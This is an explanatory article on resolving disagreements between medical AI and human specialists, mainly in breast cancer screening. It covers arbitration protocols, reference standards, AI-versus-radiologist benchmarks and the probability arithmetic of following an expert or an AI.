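# Resolving disagreements between medical AI and the few experts who can still outperform it

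## Double reading, arbitration and what counts as the right answer

On some tasks, the best medical AI systems are now more accurate than most specialists at finding signs of disease in scans, slides and photographs, though a few specialists still do better. When a system and a doctor disagree about a patient, somebody has to decide which to follow. Hospitals' procedures for this grew out of disagreements between two people. Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening, in which healthy women have regular mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram, so they needed rules for disagreement long before AI arrived.

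The Irish Times, in *Using AI to detect breast cancer that doctors miss* (2023), described one such disagreement at Bács-Kiskun County Hospital in Hungary. Two radiologists had seen no sign of cancer on a woman's mammogram. An AI system then circled several areas. Éva Ambrózay, a radiologist with more than two decades of experience, studied them, said "This is something" and ordered a biopsy. The article was published before the biopsy took place, so it does not report whether the two radiologists or the AI had been right.

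Whether it was wise to leave the decision to Ambrózay depends on whether she reads such mammograms more accurately than the AI. Suppose she had seen nothing in the circled areas and overruled it. If she is more accurate, her decision probably spares a healthy woman a needle biopsy. If the AI is more accurate, overruling it like this across many women may well do more harm than good. Her two decades of experience don't show which is more accurate. A top expert here means a specialist, whatever their seniority, whose measured accuracy on the task exceeds the AI's.

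### How two readers reach one decision

In England, the NHS Breast Screening Programme invites women every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, and two readers judge them, a practice called double reading. The readers are radiologists or other specially trained staff, such as consultant radiographers. In some services they work independently, and in others the second reader can see the first one's opinion. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. These are usually more X-rays and an ultrasound scan, followed by a biopsy if cancer is still suspected.

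If both readers see nothing, the woman gets a normal result and is invited again three years later. If their verdicts differ, her case is discordant and goes to arbitration, where one or more further readers (the arbiters) make the final recall decision. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) described two arrangements, a single third reader or a small panel, and also allowed services to arbitrate cases that both readers had flagged. The government has since withdrawn that document, but both arrangements remain in use.

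Germany sets out its procedure in a national contract, which KVSH, the doctors' association of Schleswig-Holstein, published as *Versorgung i.R. des Programms zur Früherkennung von Brustkrebs durch Mammographie-Screening* (2023). Two doctors must each read every mammogram without knowing what the other found. If either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference, which normally meets at least once a week. Both readers attend, with the programme-responsible physician, the doctor in charge of the local screening unit. They look at the images together, usually with those from earlier rounds, and try to agree. If they can't, the programme-responsible physician decides.

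### Counting right and wrong verdicts

NHS England (2024), in *Breast screening*, its guidance on cancers that appear between screening rounds, estimates that screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women. About 3 more have an interval cancer, meaning that they get a diagnosis before the next round despite a normal result. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, reported that routine double reading in the Grampian region of Scotland recalled 4.5% of women. Combining these figures gives a rough picture of what happens to 10,000 women:

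| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| Not recalled | 30 | 9,520 | 9,550 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases the readers flag, here 90 of 120, or 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases they leave unflagged, here 9,520 of 9,880, or 96.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 90 of 450, or 20%. The other 80% of recalls are false alarms.

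An AI system adds a complication because somebody has to turn its score into a verdict. Mia, the commercial system in the Grampian study, gives each mammogram a number between 0 and 1. The operating point is the score above which the system flags a case. A lower operating point catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. At the setting that de Vries and colleagues used live, Mia flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women whom routine reading had not recalled. They calculated that a stricter setting would have flagged 896 but missed one of the 11 extra cancers.

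"More accurate than the AI" therefore needs a precise definition. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) found that Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7% for the first human reader, but a specificity of 94.3% against 95.2%. (Both sensitivities look low because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that were diagnosed later.) A reader can raise her sensitivity simply by recalling more women, and an engineer can raise the AI's specificity by moving its operating point. The cleanest comparison holds one figure fixed. A specialist is more accurate than the AI if she catches more cancers than it does when its operating point is set to match her specificity.

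The same arithmetic explains why Public Health England wrote in its 2016 guidance that an arbiter "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading" but can raise specificity. With two human readers, the arbiter sees only women whom at least one reader has flagged and can only clear some of them. A cancer that both readers missed never reaches the arbiter. An AI that reads every scan also sends the arbiter women whom no human has flagged. When the arbiter accepts a correct flag of that kind, the programme finds a cancer that double reading would have missed. Arbitration used to consist of ruling out false alarms, but it now also determines how many cancers the programme finds early, and it isn't obvious that the same people are good at both.

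### One woman under eight protocols

Suppose a woman has a faint mark in her left breast. Two human readers each call her mammogram normal, but an AI scores it slightly above its usual decision threshold.

In a service that has no AI and arbitrates only when the two readers disagree, no arbiter sees her mammogram, because neither reader flagged the mark. Her next screening is in three years. If one reader had flagged it, a third reader or a panel would have reviewed her images with both readers' notes and sketches and made the final decision. If both had flagged it, she would have gone straight to further tests.

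Other NHS services arbitrate every recall. For her the result is the same, since nobody recalled her, but the rule matters for women whom both readers flag. The arbiter sees the same images and notes and again makes the final decision, so one person can overrule two colleagues who agree. Arbitrating every recall is also more work. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two London centres. Under human double reading, the centre that arbitrated only cases where the readers disagreed sent 3.9% of women to arbitration, and the centre that arbitrated every recall sent 11.3%.

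A consensus panel would probably not have helped her either. *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, described the Irish version, in which three to five radiologists meet to review discordant mammograms and decide as a group. Some of them may already have read the case and can defend their verdict in person, whereas a lone arbiter has only the notes. In Germany, the programme-responsible physician can break a deadlock. Under the German contract, the case of a woman whom both readers passed can still go to the conference, but only if the radiographer who took the images marked her as clinically suspicious.

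When the AI replaces the second reader, the case is discordant if the woman's one human reader calls the scan normal and the AI flags it. If the AI doesn't flag it either, no second person looks at her mammogram. In the study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of readers arbitrated discordant cases, and their joint decision was final. They first looked at the woman's current images and any from the previous round, then saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks at the same time. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but showed no scores, so a box that had barely crossed the threshold looked the same as one with a very high score. The arbiters also had evidence that the AI lacked, since Google's system analysed only the current images. This could give even a weaker reader a reason to overrule it.

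The Hungarian clinics use AI as an additional reader after two humans have finished. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023, with Ambrózay among the co-authors) describes the protocol. Two radiologists read the scan as usual, with an arbiter if they disagree. If they decide against recall and the AI flags the case, an additional arbiter reviews the images with the suspicious regions marked and, in routine use, decides alone. In Grampian, de Vries and colleagues gave this decision to two or three senior readers and told them to recall women for subtle changes as well as plainly suspicious ones. Under this protocol, the woman with the faint mark is an AI-only flag, a case that the AI marks as suspicious but no human reader does. The arbiter knows from the start that the human readers judged her scan normal.

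The University of Aberdeen's *More breast cancers detected in first evaluation of breast screening AI* quotes a patient, Barbara, whose cancer Mia detected. Doctors told her that the human eye would not have picked it up. But under the Grampian protocol, senior readers had to agree to a recall before anyone could test her, so presumably they could see something once the AI had marked the place.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied an alert shown to German radiologists during reading. The radiologist first judges the mammogram without seeing any marks. If the radiologist calls it normal but the AI's score is very high, a warning appears with the suspicious region marked, and the same radiologist accepts or rejects it. The developers chose a threshold that about 1.5% of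 examinations would cross, so a borderline score would probably not trigger an alert. If an alert did appear, accepting it would send the case to the consensus conference, where the programme-responsible physician could still decide against recall. If the radiologist rejected it, that decision would usually be final, even though the alert contradicts their own verdict, because the other reader sees the AI's result only if they also chose to use the AI software.

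Warren and colleagues raise the possibility of sending women with very high AI scores straight to further tests, without an arbiter. The screening centre's staff would decide whom to recall in advance, by agreeing on a threshold for all women without seeing any of their images. The clinicians who carry out the tests would make the final decision on whether anyone needs a biopsy. The woman with the faint mark would score below such a threshold and go to ordinary arbitration.

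The remaining option is to settle the disagreement with a different test. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* covers a 2020 study in which Dembrower and colleagues used archived Swedish mammograms to work out what would happen if women with two normal readings but a high AI score were sent for further imaging, such as an MRI scan. Nobody has to arbitrate over the original mammogram. Whoever reads the new scan makes the final decision, or the pathologist does if the scan leads to a biopsy.

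### Biopsy, follow-up and expert panels

None of these protocols shows by itself who was right. Researchers also need a reference standard, which is the answer they treat as correct, and their choice of standard can determine in advance whether an expert can be found wrong.

Biopsy is the most direct way to establish the right answer. A pathologist examines the tissue and reports whether it contains cancer, regardless of the radiologist's reputation. If an expert recalls a woman and the tissue is benign, the expert raised a false alarm. But only women whom somebody recalled have biopsies. If Ambrózay had dismissed the red circles, there would have been no tissue to examine and no record of her mistake, if it was one. Old screening archives have no biopsy results for cases that only the AI flags, so a study that treats "no biopsy" as "no cancer" will mark the AI wrong each time it alone detected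 a tumour.

Warren and colleagues' data show how large the effect can be. Before arbitration, the two human readers had together flagged 100% of the cancers that screening detected. This was almost inevitable, because their own flags led to the detection. When the study also counted cancers found over the following 39 months, the figure for the same readings fell to 55.7%.

Follow-up means waiting to see who develops cancer. Warren and colleagues counted a woman as positive if she had a cancer diagnosis within those 39 months. This included interval cancers and next-round cancers, which screening finds at the following visit and may have been visible earlier. To count as negative, most women needed another normal mammogram at least two years later. This standard can show that both readers, the arbiter and the best radiologist in the country were wrong about the same woman, and it doesn't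 depend on anyone having believed the AI at the time.

Follow-up has two weaknesses besides the years of waiting. A cancer that appears two years later may not have been on the earlier image at all, so failing to flag it isn't always a mistake. An AI can also flag a woman who is later diagnosed with cancer but mark the wrong place on her image. Google's system flagged 27% of the women who went on to have interval cancers, but its sensitivity dropped to 16% when Warren and colleagues required it to have marked the site of the tumour. An arbiter who dismissed a box in the wrong place read the image correctly, but the dismissal counts as an error when judged by follow-up.

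An expert panel can address the first weakness. When a woman in England has an interval cancer, at least two reviewers independently re-examine her earlier mammogram, at first without the images from her diagnosis. NHS England estimates that about 80% of interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% showed changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% were cancers that most readers would have detected. At that rate, the readers should have caught about two of the 30 interval cancers in the table. Counting only those two as misses would give the readers a sensitivity of 90 of 92, or 98%, compared with 75% when counting all 30.

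That is a fair way to judge a colleague but a poor way to compare experts with an AI. "Not visible" here means that the reviewers did not see it. The English rules favour the readers even more, since an image counts as "unsatisfactory" only if the cancer is obvious and all reviewers agree that they would have recalled the woman. Hindsight works against the readers, because the reviewers know the woman had cancer, and NHS England warns reviewers about this. A panel can show that one expert fell short of what other experts would have done, but not that they all missed something, because their agreement is the standard. An AI that correctly marks a cancer too faint for the panel to see gets no credit, and neither does a top expert who can see what the reviewers can't.

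### How arbiters get the job

Services mostly don't choose arbiters by measured accuracy, although that would make sense if the value of arbitration depends on how the arbiter compares with the AI. Public Health England asked for more than two years in breast screening, more than 5,000 films read per year, regular work in assessment clinics and attendance at team meetings. New consultants could qualify through training instead. Arbiters also had to take part in audits and in PERFORMS, an external test scheme for mammogram readers, but the guidance set no minimum score. The local director of screening then approved each person. The guidance did make eligibility depend less on profession. According to the Society of Radiographers, only qualified clinicians could arbitrate before 2016, and the new rules admitted consultant radiographers.

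The German contract works in a similar way. A future programme-responsible physician must qualify as a reader, spend at least 160 hours at a reference centre and assess the mammograms of at least 3,000 women under supervision. The head of the centre then certifies that the doctor is fit for the role. These requirements are serious, but the physician has the final say because of the position, whether or not one of the two readers is more accurate.

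Studies of AI have mostly copied these habits. De Vries and colleagues drew their arbiters from five senior readers with at least five years' experience. The additional arbiters in the study by Ng and colleagues each read about 25,000 screens a year, roughly twice as many as the other readers. That volume is a better reason for confidence than age, but it still only measures how much they read. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the arbiters had between 3 and 36 years of experience and were grouped mainly by working patterns, to mimic clinics where people on duty together arbitrate together.

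Under the *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024), NHS readers discuss their own recall rate, positive predictive value, cancer detection rate and discrepant cancers at a yearly appraisal, and compare their results in external tests with their real-life data. A service could in principle use these records to pick its arbiters, but cancer is rare. At the rates in the table, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will see about 60 women with cancer. If that reader's true sensitivity is 75%, chance alone can move their measured sensitivity for the year anywhere between roughly 64% and 86%. An advantage of a few percentage points over the AI would be too small to detect amid that variation, so finding a top expert takes either many years of routine records or a test set with far more cancers than a normal week's screening.

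## Head-to-head tests of AI against typical and top specialists

In 2019, Alejandro Rodriguez-Ruiz, Ioannis Sechopoulos and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands compared a commercial AI program, Transpara, with 101 radiologists. They ran the program on nine sets of mammograms for which they already had the radiologists' verdicts. About a quarter of the 2,652 examinations showed cancer, compared with roughly 1 in 100 in ordinary screening.

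Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a cutoff score for suspicion. It is the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The program had an AUC of 0.84 and the radiologists averaged 0.814, according to Ridley's news report on the study in *JNCI*. The program scored higher than 62 of the 101 radiologists, but the best radiologists did better than the program in all nine sets.

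A later British comparison used PERFORMS, the test scheme that all NHS mammogram readers must take. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues ran another commercial program, Lunit Insight MMG, on test sets that 552 readers had already completed. AuntMinnie reported that, at the developer's suggested threshold, the program caught fewer cancers than the average reader (84% against 90%) but had a higher specificity (89% against 76%). When the researchers lowered the threshold until the program's specificity was about the same as the readers', its sensitivity was 91%, nearly the same as theirs. Because the program only matched the readers' average, a good many of the 552 probably did better than it did.

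Job titles are a poor way to identify the few experts who can still outperform AI. *The Second Read That Happens Before You Press Send* describes a study of nearly 578,000 scans, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. General radiologists working with AI found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Breast specialists with fellowship training, using the same tools, found 4.76, a difference that could be due to chance. Detection rates don't count false alarms and depend on which women each group screened, so the two groups may still differ in accuracy. But these figures don't support a hospital's assumption that the specialists are its top experts.

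### Radiology's Last Exam

Transpara and Lunit's program read only mammograms. General-purpose chatbots will attempt any scan, and both patients and doctors now show them difficult ones. To measure how well the chatbots do, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), which gave 50 hard cases to four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models. Each case was an X-ray, CT or MRI image, and each reader had to name the single most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

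The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. In September 2025, a typical qualified radiologist could outperform all of these models on this kind of case, so there was no need for an elaborate search for a top expert.

The choice of cases somewhat favoured the radiologists. Two experienced radiologists selected them, and kept only conditions that both had seen in the previous five years and images from which a reader could reach one unambiguous diagnosis. This is a sensible way to make a fair exam, but it excludes images that radiologists cannot read, so a model that could read some of those would get no credit for it. The English panels that review interval cancers have the same limitation.

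The gap soon narrowed. On 20 November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51% on the same 50 cases through its web version and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. One of the cases it solved was an acute appendicitis. GPT-5 had alternated between Crohn's disease and a bowel that had folded into itself, then chosen the latter. Gemini 3 Pro identified the swollen appendix, described the inflamed fat around it and ruled out the likely alternatives.

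Version 2.0 followed in July 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. The original instructions had forbidden models to express any uncertainty, but the new ones let humans and models answer "I don't know" and asked them to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. Suvrankar Datta, who founded the lab, told the medical podcast ReachMD that the confidence rating is added to the score if the diagnosis is right and subtracted if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

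Suppose a radiologist and a model each get six of ten cases right, always with a confidence of 4. Each earns 24 points. On the remaining four cases the radiologist answers "I don't know" and loses nothing. The model gives four wrong diagnoses, also with a confidence of 4, and loses 16. The radiologist finishes with 24 points and the model with 8, although both have a raw accuracy of 60%. (On this arithmetic, 200 cases would yield at most 800 points. The published scale goes up to 2,000, so the full formula must include some further weighting.)

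Radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The radiologists and the models were nearly level on raw accuracy, but a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, led on that measure. A third, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a human. Whether a radiologist outperforms the AI therefore depends on which model the hospital has bought and what it wants the model to do. The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. An arbiter can learn little from these models' confidence, since they are often just as confident when they are wrong.

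Gemini 3 Pro trailed the radiologists by 26 to 32 percentage points in November, but nearly matched their raw accuracy in version 2.0 of the test. Improvement in the model probably doesn't explain the change, because both tests used Gemini 3 Pro. The new cases may have suited it better, or the human panel may have been weaker. The "I don't know" option could also have lowered the radiologists' raw accuracy, because anyone who chose it gave up the chance of guessing correctly.

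Neither version provides much information about the best individual radiologists, because the published human scores are for whole groups. The AI scores also become outdated quickly. The lab plans to add new models on a rolling basis, and stronger models have come out since July, so 758 is best read as a minimum for what AI can now do on this test.

### How much of being best is luck

Suppose 100 radiologists each have a true accuracy of 85% and read 200 cases. They will get 170 right on average, but chance will spread their scores with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 5 cases (2.5 percentage points). The highest score will usually be a little under two and a half standard deviations above the average, at about 182 correct, or 91%. The lowest will be about 78%. Someone who saw only these scores would think the top scorer was exceptional and the bottom scorer was poor,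 even though all 100 are equally accurate.

An AI with a true accuracy of 88% would be better than any of the 100, but about ten of them would score above 88% by luck. A hospital that used this test alone to find its top experts would let those ten overrule a more accurate system.

A second test on fresh cases would expose the mistake. The luckiest reader's expected score would fall back to 85%, and only about one of the ten would beat 88% again. Real radiologists differ in skill, which makes a high score more informative. The table below compares readers of equal skill with a group in which about two thirds have true accuracies between 82% and 88%.

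| 100 readers | Best score on first test | Same reader's expected score on second test | Top ten who make the top ten again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, 200 cases each | 91% | 85% | 1 |
| Differing skill, 200 cases each | 94% | 91% | 4 |
| Differing skill, 2,000 cases each | 93% | 92% | 8 |

When specialists differ in skill and are tested on 200 cases, the top scorer really is good, but about three points of their score are luck. Six of the top ten drop out of the top ten on a retest. Using ten times as many cases mostly solves the problem. An easier remedy is to choose specialists on one set of cases and compare them with the AI on another, so that the luck that helped them get chosen doesn't raise their scores in the comparison.

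The 2019 result looks weaker in this light. On average, about 11 radiologists read each examination, and each radiologist read about 280. A rough calculation suggests that even if every radiologist had the same true AUC of 0.814, at least one would have scored above the program's 0.84 by chance in most of the nine sets. Some of the radiologists who beat the program were probably better than it, since 101 people are unlikely to be equally skilled. But the study identified the best radiologists by their scores on the same cases it used to compare them with the program, so its results can't show how many would beat it again on a new set of cases.

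PERFORMS has this problem on a larger scale. Each test has 60 examinations, and the sets in Chen's study included 70 breasts with cancer, or about 35 per test. If all 552 readers had a true sensitivity of 90% and every cancer were equally hard to see, about 14 readers would find all 35 by luck. Because PERFORMS tests the same workforce repeatedly, comparing readers' ranks between rounds could show whether the same people stay on top. A strong correlation would be good evidence that top experts exist in useful numbers.

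AI scores also vary by chance. In three runs on the same images from the first version of RadLE, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26, 29.5 and 30 out of 50. That spread of 8 percentage points is larger than the 6-point lead its web version had over the trainees in a single run.

Specialists who outperform an AI system may lose that lead after they start working with it. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. When they worked without the tool, their detection rate for precancerous growths had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Still, such specialists should be tested again after working with the system for some time.

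### Comparisons with generalists and exam standards

Outside imaging, one of the most widely reported results of autumn 2026 compared AI with generalists, not specialists. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnoses a patient step by step while simulating a panel of clinical experts, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026).

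General physicians are a reasonable comparison for the care a patient gets at a first appointment. But a general physician who is baffled by a rare heart condition refers the patient to a cardiologist, and one who suspects an unusual infection calls an infectious disease specialist. Since no single doctor is a top expert in every disease, researchers who wanted to compare MAI-DxO with top experts would have to match each case with a specialist in that disease.

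MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as the general physicians, but the size of that lead doesn't show whether it would outperform the typical specialist. In the first version of RadLE, qualified radiologists were nearly twice as accurate as radiology trainees. If specialists outperform generalists by a similar factor on Microsoft's cases, MAI-DxO is somewhat ahead of the typical specialist. But the factor could easily be larger, since a radiology trainee knows more radiology than a general physician knows about most rare diseases, and in that case MAI-DxO might be behind.

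Specialist exams have a different limitation, which is that the standard for passing is some way below the level of the best specialists. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested their company's radiology model on a simulated part of the exam that British radiologists take to qualify, and it was the only system they tried that reached the pass mark. They set that mark by the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each question, so a pass shows only that a model does better than the weakest acceptable radiologist.

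A high exam score does not guarantee professional-level work. An earlier version of the model scored 51.4 out of 60 on a simulation of another part of the exam, which only 40–59% of human candidates pass at the first attempt. Yet in a 2025 evaluation run with the American College of Radiology, reviewers judged its draft reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. The human standard was also imperfect, since reviewers rejected about a fifth of the radiologists' reports.

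### Where specialists still do better

Evidence from outside radiology suggests that the cases that are hard for AI are not always the ones that are hard for doctors. Spain selects its trainee specialists in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy through national multiple-choice exams. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, gave 839 questions from the January 2026 exams to 12 configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The best configuration answered 94.8% correctly.

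García-Hidalgo then compared how hard each question was for the models and for the human candidates. The correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions ranked in the same order of difficulty for both groups and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. In a simulation where the models were uniformly better versions of the candidates, it was 0.63. So some of the models' mistakes were on questions that people found easy. The candidates were not yet specialists, and exam questions are more clear-cut than real cases. Even so, a doctor who is less accurate than the AI overall may still be the one to follow on certain kinds of case.

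Images seem to be one such kind. The models' odds of answering correctly were about a third as high on questions with an image as on other questions, even when they could see the image. These models were older than the top ones in RadLE 2.0, and the weakness may have shrunk since. It is consistent with the first version of RadLE, in which models that did well on written exams fell far behind radiologists when the answers depended on an image.

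AI can also do poorly on rare findings. Datta told ReachMD that some chest X-ray systems are very good at detecting pneumonia but poor at detecting collarbone fractures or small lung nodules, because their training data included few examples. Different products have different gaps. Datta said systems trained on patients in northern India often miss obvious fluid around the lungs in patients from the south. Datta gave no figures, so these remarks only suggest where researchers should look. If Datta is right, a radiologist could outperform AI on collarbone fractures but not on pneumonia, and could lose that advantage if the hospital changed supplier.

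Specialists also have information that the system lacks, such as the earlier mammograms that the London arbiters could consult. Datta gives the example of a doctor who knows that a patient will never finish a cheap 30-day course of treatment and prescribes a more expensive one-week course instead. Giving the AI the same information would remove some of this advantage. A hospital can pass on old scans fairly easily, but doctors often don't write down what they know about a patient's habits.

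How a test is marked also affects who comes out ahead. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of unusual cases from real patients, fails a model that picks the right option after misreading the scan. For free-text answers, an expert decides whether acting on the answer would be acceptable care for that patient. This marking is stricter than RadLE's, which covered only the diagnosis. The difference matters to an arbiter, who has to decide whether to believe the AI's reported findings. ClinEdge's marking also makes the expert's reading the standard, as in the interval cancer reviews.

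The cases on which specialists outperform AI keep changing. Another model solved the appendicitis image within about three months of GPT-5's failure on it. A hospital that wanted to give its specialists the final decision on certain kinds of case would have to check, with each new version of the software, that they were still more accurate than the AI on those cases. For rare conditions, it could take years to collect enough patients to tell.

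## What probability theory says about following the expert or the AI

Suppose a hospital has done that checking and found that its top expert reads 92% of scans correctly and its AI 90%. Both give a yes-or-no answer to whether the scan shows disease. Following the expert whenever they disagree is better than always following the AI, but the expert will still be wrong in nearly half of the disagreements.

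### Who is right when they disagree

Write a for the AI's accuracy and e for the expert's. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by the AI on a scan makes it neither more nor less likely that the expert also misreads it. On a yes-or-no question, two judges disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The AI alone is right with probability a(1 − e), and the expert alone with probability e(1 − a). The AI's share of the disagreements is therefore:

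P(AI right | disagreement) = a(1 − e) / [a(1 − e) + e(1 − a)]

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.92, the numerator is 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.072 and the denominator is 0.072 + 0.92 × 0.10 = 0.164. The AI is right in 44% of disagreements and the expert in 56%. For 1,000 scans, the four possible outcomes are:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 828 | 72 |
| AI wrong | 92 | 8 |

Always following the expert gives 92% accuracy, two percentage points more than always following the AI. An arbiter who always picked the right side would be wrong only about the 8 scans that both misread, and would reach 99.2%. The hospital could therefore gain about seven more points by working out when the AI is right and the expert is wrong.

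An imperfect arbiter would still do better than always following the expert if they picked the right side in more than 56% of the 164 disagreements, since the expert is right in 56% of them. An arbiter who was right 70% of the time would bring overall accuracy to 94.3%, while one who tossed a coin would bring it to 91.0%.

If all errors were independent, the arbiter wouldn't have to be a top expert. A third reader who was only 75% accurate, much weaker than both the expert and the AI, would still raise overall accuracy to 95.1%. But that reader would need to be 75% accurate on the disputed scans. A scan that divides a very good radiologist and a very good AI is probably harder than average, and someone who reads three quarters of all scans correctly may do little better than a coin flip on those.

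### When both make the same mistakes

Difficult scans also undermine the assumption that the AI and the expert make errors independently. A faint tumour is hard for both to see, so they will tend to miss some of the same ones. The table keeps their accuracies at 90% and 92% and changes only how many of 1,000 scans both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Expert right in disagreements | Accuracy of a perfect arbiter |
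|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (independent errors) | 164 | 56% | 99.2% |
| 40 | 100 | 60% | 96% |
| 70 | 40 | 75% | 93% |
| 80 | 20 | 100% | 92% |

The case for following the expert gets stronger as her errors and the AI's overlap more. In the last row, she is wrong only where the AI is also wrong, so consulting the AI can't improve on her verdicts.

In practice, clinicians' and AI's errors do overlap. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven earlier studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one of them, 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. Their initial diagnoses were right 77% of the time and the AI's 73%. According to the published counts, both were wrong in 13% of readings, compared with about 6% if their errors had been independent.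 A perfect arbiter could therefore have reached at most 87% accuracy, rather than 94%. The endoscopists were right in 58% of the disagreements. Someone who knew only the two accuracies and assumed independent errors would have predicted 55%, which is fairly close, but would have badly overestimated what arbitration could add.

### Why most AI-only flags are false

So far, a missed disease and a false alarm have counted equally, but they can't count equally in screening, where very few people have the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of 10,000 women (0.8%) have cancer, that the human readers together have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 96%, and that the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

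Bayes' rule shows how much to believe an AI-only flag. It multiplies the odds of disease before a piece of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence occurs in people with the disease than in people without it:

- Before anyone reads the mammogram, the odds of cancer are 80 to 9,920, or 1 to 124.
- The human readers call it normal. They do so for 25% of women with cancer and 96% of women without, a ratio of 0.26, and the odds fall to 1 to 476.
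- The AI flags it. It flags 90% of women with cancer and 5% of women without, a ratio of 18, and the odds rise to 18 to 476, or about 1 to 26.

The flag multiplies the woman's odds of cancer by 18, but she still has a 96% chance of being healthy. The AI flags 18 of the 20 cancers that the readers miss, but it also flags 476 of the 9,523 healthy women whom the readers had cleared. This calculation again assumes independent errors. If the AI found every cancer that the readers found, only 12 of its 72 correct flags would be for cancers the readers missed, and the chance of cancer after an AI-only flag would fall from 3.6% to 2.5%. In the Grampian study, that chance was 0.8%.

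An arbiter who dismissed all 494 AI-only flags would be right 96% of the time but would miss 18 of the 80 cancers. She would score well in an audit that counted correct decisions, even though she had discarded everything the AI could add.

A more useful arbiter might recall 60 of the 494 women and find cancer in 12 of those 60. One in five of her recalls would then be correct, the same as in the English example in the first section. She would dismiss the other 434 flags, correctly for 428 women and wrongly for six who had cancer. Nobody could tell from a single dismissal whether she was a good arbiter or someone who ignored the AI.

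A programme could also do without an arbiter and apply a fixed rule. Campagner and colleagues point out that requiring both judges to agree before declaring disease can be more accurate than the human alone when the disease is rare, because it removes false alarms. The illustrative figures show why accuracy is a poor way to choose among such rules:

| Rule | Cancers found (of 80) | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
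|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the human readers | 60 | 397 | 95.8% |
| Follow the AI | 72 | 496 | 95.0% |
| Recall only if both flag | 54 | 20 | 99.5% |
| Recall if either flags | 78 | 873 | 91.3% |
| Recall nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.2% |

The most accurate rule finds six fewer cancers than the readers alone, and the second most accurate is to close the programme. Recalling every woman whom either side flags finds 18 more cancers than following the readers, but it also raises 476 more false alarms, or about 26 for each extra cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a needless recall is compared with a late diagnosis, which probability theory can't determine.

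### When a combination beats the best judge

A hospital could pool the expert's and the AI's judgments with other people's instead of choosing between the two. Ralf Kurvers of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development led a study of when pooling works for doctors, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the researchers tried adopting either the majority's diagnosis or the most confident doctor's. Either rule could beat the best doctor in the group, but only if the members were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, following the best doctor worked better.

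If a judge who is right 92% of the time votes with two who are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.6% of the time. If the other two are right only 75% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 90.8%, below the best judge's own, because the weaker pair outvotes her more often when she is right than when she is wrong.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* describes the same pattern in X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine. It recommends pooling the raters' verdicts when nobody knows who is best, since the group at least beats the average rater. Most screening services don't know which of their raters is best.

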